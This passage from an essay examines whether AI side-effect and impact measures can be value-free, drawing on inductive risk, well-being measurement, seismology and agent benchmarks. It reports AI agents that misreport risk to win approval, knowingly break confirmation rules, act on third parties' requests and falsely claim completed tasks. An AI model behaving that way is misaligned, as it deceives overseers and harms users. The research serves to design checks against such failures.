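Other philosophers doubt that reporting probabilities removes the problem. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of how they have to report their results. If an adviser can only choose between "unlikely", "possible" and "likely", for example, they have to decide where 8% belongs. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019), Hicks, Magnus and Wright argue that even scientists who hedge their reports have to balance saying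 more against avoiding error. "Between 1% and 20%" is more likely to be right than "between 7% and 9%", but it gives an operator less information.

### Judgments that enter with the evidence

Letting operators choose the cut-off would not help if somebody's judgment about errors had already influenced the probabilities. Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that this happens because scientists risk error long before they reach a conclusion, including when they classify their evidence.

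Douglas's main example is a study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours. Pathologists later reclassified the same slides of female rats' livers twice, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Douglas compares the number of rats in which they found liver tumours:

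| Daily dose, in billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

Compared with no dioxin, a dose of 10 raised the share of rats with tumours by about 30 percentage points in the 1978 reading, 35 in the 1980 reading and 16 in the 1990 reading. Someone forecasting the risk from dioxin would get a different probability from each reading.

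The seven pathologists who examined the slides in 1990 could not agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Counting every borderline growth as a tumour may make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, which leads to needless costs for industry, while counting none may make it look safer than it is, which harms public health. Douglas concludes that pathologists have to weigh these errors against each other. Hiding the dose from them would not have solved the problem, because most borderline growths were at the two higher doses, where other liver damage revealed the dose.

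The example doesn't show how much of the difference came from values. The 1990 team used a newer classification system, which may simply have been better. All three readings also found a statistically significant increase at the two higher doses and none at the lowest, so the pathologists disagreed about how large the effect was, not whether there was one.

Even with that agreement, the effect of the lowest dose is uncertain. If it gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, there would still be about a 60% chance of seeing no extra cases among 50 rats. Scientists then have to assume either that there is a safe dose or that any dose carries some risk. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about a hundred times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not. Similarly, a designer who sees no gas leak in 50 simulations of a plan can't rule out leaks that happen one time in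 a hundred.

Douglas limits the argument to cases where a mistake is reasonably likely and would affect people outside the research. A chemist who works out how much oxygen a well-understood reaction releases doesn't need to consider anyone's values. The same is true of an AI system that reports the chemist's figure.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject the broader argument. They think it shows only that scientists can be wrong, which everyone already accepts. They point out that a statistical significance test helps scientists decide whether to trust a piece of data, and that scientists accept a theory only after checking it by several methods. Bringing in social values would make agreement harder, because people disagree about those too. But Uygun Tunç and Tunç allow that a narrower version of the argument may apply to policy advice and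 to science done in a hurry. A forecast of side effects resembles both, since operators need it before the system acts.

The dispute continues. Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* offers a new defence of Jeffrey's reply, while Brown's *For Values in Science* describes a near consensus against value-free science among philosophers who specialise in the subject.

### Is "impact" a mixed claim?

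Perfect forecasts would end the argument about errors, but the words in a report could still contain value judgments. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018), Alexandrova calls an empirical claim about a cause or correlation "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment about what that variable is. For example, "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is mixed because researchers can test it only after deciding whether well-being means feeling happy, being satisfied with one's life or functioning well.

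"This plan will release 2 tonnes of gas" is a purely empirical claim, whereas "this plan will do serious damage to the town" is mixed. "This plan has a large impact" is empirical if impact means displaced mass, but mixed if it means change that matters to people. Turner's account of impact is also mixed, because somebody has to decide which sense of "want" it uses. A designer who tests a system with a value-free measure and then calls it "low-impact" has switched meanings, unless the designer explains that the word refers only to mass.

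The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed a way to keep such judgments out of science. In Alexandrova's reconstruction, scientists would make only conditional claims, such as "if well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes reduce it", and leave others to decide what well-being is. An AI system could likewise report that a plan has a low impact if impact means mass and a high impact if it means danger to health.

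Alexandrova objects that there are too many definitions of well-being to report them all, so somebody has to choose. The choices also recur throughout a study. Researchers who define well-being as authentic happiness, for example, then have to decide what makes happiness authentic. Alexandrova adds that scientists learn about values from facts, as when psychologists who have studied orphans in institutions conclude that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being. A strict division of labour between measuring and judging would waste that knowledge.

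Alexandrova thinks mixed claims can still be objective if researchers state the value judgments behind their measures, check whether the result holds under other reasonable judgments and, if it doesn't, consult the people concerned. The check matters because results can differ sharply. In one study she cites, a high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. As an example of consultation, she describes how Britain's statistics office asked the public between 2010 and 2012 which measures of national well-being to use.

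The designer of an impact report could follow all three rules. At the chemical plant, the system could state that it ranks waste by mass, then rank it again by toxicity as a check. The order would reverse, and the operators could ask the people downwind which measure to use. The report would still contain value judgments, but the people affected would know whose they were and could object.

### What seismologists gave up

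In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge (2025) challenges the last of these rules. Philosophers who want the public to help design measures assume that many different designs could become successful quantities. Ohnesorge doubts this and uses the history of earthquake measurement to explain why.

Early seismologists measured intensity, which is how strongly an earthquake shakes a particular place. The Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels, identified by signs that ranged from seismograph readings to "general panic". People in earthquake zones sent in reports, and the resulting maps helped locate faults and dangerous areas. But intensity was not a proper quantity, because nobody could show that the step from level 3 to level 5 was as large as the step from 7 to 9. Different signs could also put the same earthquake at different levels in the same place.

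In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale that gives each earthquake a single number:

M = log₁₀ (A / A₀(d))

A is the largest swing on a seismograph at distance d from the earthquake, and A₀(d) is the swing that a standard earthquake would produce at that distance. An earthquake with a swing 1,000 times the standard therefore has magnitude 3. Keiiti Aki's later moment scale measures the source itself by multiplying together the area of the fault that slipped, the distance it slipped and the rigidity of the rock. Seismologists using different instruments in different regions can measure the same moment.

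To get a proper quantity, seismologists had to change what "size" meant and set aside what residents cared about. An earthquake under a desert can have the same seismic moment as one that destroys a city. Ohnesorge concludes that a measure often cannot both be a successful quantity and reflect the values of the people it affects.

This history is encouraging for impact measures in one way, because "How big was the earthquake?" was once as value-laden a question as "How big was the impact?", and scientists found a way to answer it without asking what anyone had lost. But people could no longer use the answer to tell which houses would fall. Ohnesorge acknowledges that seismologists in this century had to revive intensity scales, which are based on people's reports, to make progress in reducing earthquake risk. An impact penalty developed in the same way would be precise but would not protect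 the vase.

The seismology case bears more heavily on penalties than on reports. A regularizer penalizes the step from 3 to 5 exactly as much as the step from 7 to 9, which is a mistake if the scale resembles Rossi–Forel. Operators don't need a common unit to understand a report that a plan will crack walls in one village and cause panic in another, so a report can be useful even if nobody ever turns impact into a proper quantity. Seismology is only one case, though, and Ohnesorge does not recommend it as a model for other sciences.

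### When the list is too long to read

The plant's operators need the list sorted if they have time to read only the first 20 of its 11,120 entries. Yudkowsky proposed sorting by size, but a list sorted by mass might begin with cooling water and put the poisonous gas on line 400. The same measure that made a bad penalty would then determine which entries the operators never see. Sorting by toxicity would move the gas to the top, but it would also move the entry for a noise that keeps the town awake further down the list.

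The length of the list also depends on how the system divides its effects. If it reports only releases of at least 1 tonne, it can describe 2 tonnes of gas as forty releases of 50 kilograms and report none of them. It can also hide the gas by combining everything into "changes in air quality".

Operators could search the list instead of reading it. For example, an operator might ask whether anything in the plan affects drinking water, and the system would return the relevant entries with their probabilities. The operator's values would then determine the questions, which fits the intended division of labour. But an operator who forgot to mention the vase will probably also forget to ask about it.

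A partial remedy is to produce several short lists, such as the ten largest effects by mass, by toxicity and by number of people affected. Somebody has to choose the categories, but an effect goes unnoticed only if it is too small to make any of the lists. Choosing categories requires much less information about values than setting a full set of weights, and operators can add a category when they find a gap.

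### When the system reports on its own plan

British developers supply the information for assessments of their own projects. An AI system that lists the effects of its own plan has a similar conflict of interest. Yudkowsky warns that if operators can approve consequences, designers have to make sure the system does not come to prefer approval, because it might then seek approval that people would give only by mistake.

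Suppose a system earns 100 points when operators approve its plan, and they reject any plan with more than a 1% chance of a gas leak. The true chance for its plan is 1.1%. If the system reports 0.9%, it gets the 100 points, so training favours the false report even if nobody intended it.

Operators could check past forecasts against what happened. Once they agree on what qualifies as a leak, they only have to count. But to distinguish a true rate of 1.1% from a reported 0.9% with reasonable confidence, they would need roughly 10,000 forecasts of that kind. If the plant runs one such plan a week, collecting them would take almost two centuries.

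The designer could also reward accuracy. Under a standard rule, a forecaster who reports probability q loses (1 − q)² points if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the average loss is lowest when q equals p, and a false report adds (q − p)² to it. Reporting 0.9% instead of 1.1% adds only 0.002² = 0.000004 points, while approval is worth 100 points. The designer would have to multiply the accuracy score by more than 25 million for the honest report to score higher.

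A simpler option is to have a different system write the report and to reward it only for accuracy. The reporter then gains nothing when operators approve a plan, so even a small penalty for a false forecast encourages accuracy. The planner can still look for plans whose harms the reporter fails to predict, and two systems trained on the same data may overlook the same harms. The accuracy score doesn't penalize these omissions, because it covers only the effects that somebody thought to include in the forecast.

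## Do today's AI agents need a value-neutral measure?

A designer could now ask a language model which effects to include in the forecast, and its answer would probably include the poisonous gas and the vase even if the designer hadn't mentioned them. The first proposals for impact measures were for a machine that couldn't help in this way. Yudkowsky's imagined system could learn biology, but not which biological changes people care about. Language models also learn from novels, complaints, medical advice and court judgments, in which people often explain what they would hate to lose.

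This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that "any change" is far simpler to specify than "any bad change". A designer can now write "any change the owner would mind" and rely on the model's training to identify the exceptions. The rule still depends on value judgments, but the designer no longer has to write down what people value.

Training can't supply every fact an agent needs, such as where the water in Armstrong's bucket came from. A model that is told the water came from a dead husband's last bath can predict that his widow would object to spilling it. A robot that sees only a bucket can't predict this, however much text about grief it was trained on, so it has to work out whose water it is or ask.

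### Learning which side effects people mind

Researchers tried both approaches before language models were good enough to help. Lindner and colleagues describe work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, whose system asked a human overseer which features of its surroundings it could change, choosing the questions whose answers would be most informative. Suppose a robot's short route requires moving a rug, and its long route requires moving the rug and a lamp. It should ask about the rug first, because if the answer is yes, it can take the short route without asking about the lamp, and if the answer is no, both routes are ruled out.

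Rohin Shah and colleagues instead had a system infer people's preferences from how they had already arranged the world. Suppose a vase stands in a busy corridor. The chance that somebody would have broken it by now is 90% if nobody cares about it and 10% if people do. If the system starts with even odds that people care, finding the vase whole raises the probability that they do to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 90%.

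The inference is weaker for things that are expensive to change. A river may be polluted because nobody can afford to clean it, and a locked gate may reflect the landowner's wishes rather than the neighbours'. The method mostly reveals the preferences of people who had the power to arrange things.

In a third approach, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein trained a separate reward function that penalised bad side effects. The system then reduced those side effects while staying close to the best plan for its task, so somebody had to decide how far it could depart from that plan.

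By 2026, researchers could start with a language model that had already learned a good deal about people's preferences and train it to ask before acting. *Small agents should know what their tools do* tested this with small models and simulated tools (functions an agent can call, such as one that sends an email). The training examples showed an office assistant that asked the user before deleting an event or sending a message. The habit carried over only partly to an online shop, which was not in the training examples. Models given no labels describing each tool's effects tied the habit to particular tool names, and adding the labels helped only a little. A model can therefore learn when to ask in an office without learning that people generally want to be asked before irreversible actions.

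### Knowing what people mind and acting on it

A model can also break a rule it has been given. In the same study, one model's instructions required confirmation before any irreversible action. Before its extra training, that model still deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times in one set of tests.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which leading models recognised that they were violating a constraint and went ahead anyway. It also describes a failure that doesn't depend on the model's values. When a conversation becomes too long for a model to process, software replaces the earlier part with a summary, and that summary can omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting".

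These failures don't refute the argument from redundancy. A fairly poor check can still help more than a second opinion from a good model that makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a model overlooks or ignores 5 in every 100 serious side effects, and a separate check misses 20 in every 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 in 100 gets past both. If the designer replaces the check with a second request to the same model, and it repeats its mistakes, all 5 get through.

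This is a strong argument for independence, but a check can be independent without being value-free. Hospital staff could list the machines that an agent must never switch off. The list would be full of value judgments, but it would not inherit the model's errors. A value-free check has two further advantages. Engineers can test it without agreeing about ethics, and a simple program can apply it, so a persuasive message can't cause it to make an exception. These advantages matter only if the check detects the harms that people care about.

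### What developers instruct their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The 2025 version lists controlling side effects as a way to limit execution errors, which are mistakes in carrying out a task that the model has understood (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

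OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. One of the Spec's five values is minimising harm, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Which consequences are foreseeable depends on evidence, but deciding which of them are harms requires a value judgment.

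In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, compares the two versions. He reports that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from "root" level, which only OpenAI controls, to "user" level, where users can explicitly override it. If someone tells an agent to clear out a folder without asking about each file, the agent may do so, however many files the folder holds. The rule therefore depends more on the user's consent than on the size of the change. Mowshowitz regrets the move but notes an AI model's opinion that it changes little, given what users could already do.

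Another rule that remains at root level says that, unless explicitly told otherwise, a model must "treat the side effects of its actions as real", even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Whether a server is real is a factual question, but OpenAI has decided which mistake it would rather risk. Treating a simulated server as real wastes some effort, while the opposite mistake could damage somebody's business. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since intended effects are just as real.

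Anthropic relies even more openly on values. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company hopes that its model Claude will have good values, as a person can, and will help society as well as the people it works with. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's summary of the document, includes the aim of avoiding actions that are "inappropriate, dangerous, or harmful". Nobody can apply those words by measuring how much an action changes. Anthropic also warns in the constitution that humanity has to avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". Engineers may be able to test whether something is recoverable, but they can't call it a mistake without knowing what people wanted.

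Neither company can assume that its models follow these instructions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In OpenAI's earlier compliance tests, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s, so a noticeable share of their behaviour fell short. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* describes significant gaps in the public evidence on whether models follow such documents.

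### How tests define collateral damage

Researchers who test agents have to decide which changes count as damage. Li and colleagues define destructive side effects as actions such as deleting files or sending unintended messages as a by-product of pursuing a legitimate goal. Someone who applies this definition has to know what the user intended.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) turns the user's intention into something a program can check. Its test, BACKDROP, uses 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps, including email and payments. Each task has an original version and others with up to four everyday complications, such as a message from somebody who wants a different result, or a tool that fails without reporting whether its action went through. The user's instruction and the correct result stay the same across versions, so any difference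 in an agent's success rate must come from the complications.

An agent can open every app in this world, but only the apps needed for the user's request are in scope. A program compares the databases before and after each run, checks the log of the agent's actions and flags any attempt to change something in an out-of-scope app. It does not flag an agent for opening or reading one. The program separately records collateral damage, which Lia and Dipta define as an irreversible effect outside the scope of the task.

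| Share of runs, averaged over 16 models | Original tasks | All complications added |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted change in an out-of-scope app | 0.5% | 17.9% |
| Irreversible effect outside the task | 1.5% | 20.0% |

The figures in the second row are higher because an agent can do something irreversible and unwanted in an app that the task requires, such as paying the wrong person. The low figures for the original tasks are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the models respected the user's wishes, since those tasks gave them little reason to use other apps. The high figures don't show how often agents cause damage in ordinary use, because Lia and Dipta designed the complications to mislead agents.

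BACKDROP's definition of collateral damage doesn't depend on the size of a change. An agent that deletes ten thousand emails at the user's request causes no collateral damage, while one that sends a single unrequested message does. Once someone has set the scope, the program can apply it without judging whether a change was good. But the scope comes from what one person wanted, so BACKDROP is value-free only in how it applies that scope.

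With that choice of scope, the program misses some harms and flags some favours. An assistant that reserves every meeting room for a manager stays within the manager's request, even though nobody else can hold a meeting. If an assistant books a restaurant and also adds the booking to the user's calendar, the program would flag the entry if the task didn't require the calendar, though the user may be pleased with it. The program never flags reading, so an agent could also read somebody's diary without being flagged. Lia and Dipta acknowledge that they did not test for leaks of sensitive information.

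Agents often acted on other people's requests to change the task, and did so about as often when the change moved money or passwords as when somebody could have reversed it. The share of runs in which an agent falsely claimed to have completed the task or taken an action also rose from 27.4% to 61.4%. These findings support a check that considers whether an action is reversible and does not rely on the agent's own account.

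### Can a machine check whether a change is reversible?

Such a check has become more useful as agents have gained the ability to change things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. It estimates that tools that modify something, rather than only reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65% of use in 16 months.

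Reversibility is the most promising factual criterion for deciding which of those modifications need approval. An engineer can delete a test file, run the recovery command and compare the result with the original, without considering what the file was for. Relative reachability formalizes the same idea. Lindner and colleagues mention an attempt to learn reversibility from physics, based on the intuition that irreversible actions tend to increase disorder. That intuition fits a broken vase but not a sent email, which can't be taken back even though the mailbox is no more disorderly than before.

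*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools into five classes, from R0 to R4. The examples in this table come from its registry.

| Class | Example | Suggested rule for the agent | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | reading a database | act freely | 333 |
| R1, restorable | saving a version of some code | act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable at a known cost | creating a database table | ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
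| R3, hard to recover | closing a browser tab | ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | overwriting database records | never act alone | 115 |

An action belongs in R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible can restore that state alone, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The first two conditions concern records and permissions, and the third explains why deleting a public post doesn't undo it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* makes its own distinction between reversible and irreversible actions "by consequence, not by mechanism", so sending an email counts as irreversible because people have read it.

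Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Sufi's ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher, meaning more cautious, for 67 and were lower for 6. Sufi put 2 of the sampled tools in R1 and 65 in R4, compared with 31 and 34 in the registry.

The match rate of about half is poor evidence of how well independent people would agree. Sufi is a co-author of the study, and an AI system proposed 139 of the ratings, which Sufi approved in batches. AI had also helped draft the registry. The sample included every tool in R1 and R2, though these make up less than a tenth of the registry, so the rate may not hold for all 536 tools. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat it as a measure of accuracy and call for a blind review by several people.

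### Disagreements about facts and about what counts as restored

Some of the mismatches were factual mistakes. For example, the AI system recommended R0 for a tool that searches a web page, because it missed an option that saves the results to a file. Anyone who reads the tool's documentation can correct this mistake.

Experiments can settle other factual questions. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a simple form, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's command. Chromium and Firefox restored the unsaved text, but Safari did not. Closing a tab therefore doesn't belong to a single class, but engineers can find out what happens in each case. In another test, the documented way to undo a saved version of some code failed to restore the record of an unfinished merge.

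Other mismatches arose because Sufi's assumptions differed from the registry's about who has to carry out the recovery and whether other people might see the change. Suppose an agent moves a meeting, and the calendar automatically notifies the guests. The agent can move the meeting back, but it can't make the guests forget the notification. Under the registry's convention, a side notification doesn't raise the class, but a message deliberately sent to outsiders belongs in R4. A reviewer who counts every notification would choose a higher class, even if there were no dispute about who received what.

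Small leftovers cause a similar problem. In one experiment, deleting a newly created database table left behind an empty internal table. The database's owner would probably not care, but the result isn't identical to the original. Waghmare and Sufi handle this by letting R2 cover an "accepted equivalent state", which requires someone to decide which states are acceptable.

The most serious case is the loss of a colleague's work. Suppose an agent edits one paragraph of a file, and a colleague then improves another. If the agent restores its saved copy, the file is exactly as it was before the agent started, and the colleague's improvement is gone. This happened in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the saved copy with both sets of changes removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, the method stopped and left the decision to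 a person.

Whether the first recovery succeeded depends on the baseline. It restored the starting state perfectly, but it destroyed a colleague's work that would have existed if the agent had done nothing. Most people would compare the result here with what would have happened without the agent. That baseline becomes uncertain when the colleague was responding to the agent's edit, since nobody knows what the colleague would have written otherwise. Even if engineers record every change to the file, they still have to decide whose changes an undo should preserve.

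Even a perfect test of reversibility would not measure harm. An agent could freeze a company's payroll for a week and then restore it exactly, after some employees had missed their rent. Sending a thank-you note is harmless, but it can't be undone once somebody has read the note. Waghmare and Sufi accept this and want developers to use the classes alongside judgments of severity.

The reversibility classes did not save any human attention. Waghmare and Sufi applied them to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often an agent would have had to stop for approval. In 1,209 harmless runs, a simple rule that required approval for every change would have stopped it 1,895 times, and the rule based on reversibility would have stopped it 1,904 times. The reversibility rule caught all 29 of the harmful actions that they could trace, while the simple rule caught 18. But it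 caught the other 11 only because it treated web access as a way for private data to leak. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web access as ordinary reading, it also caught 18.
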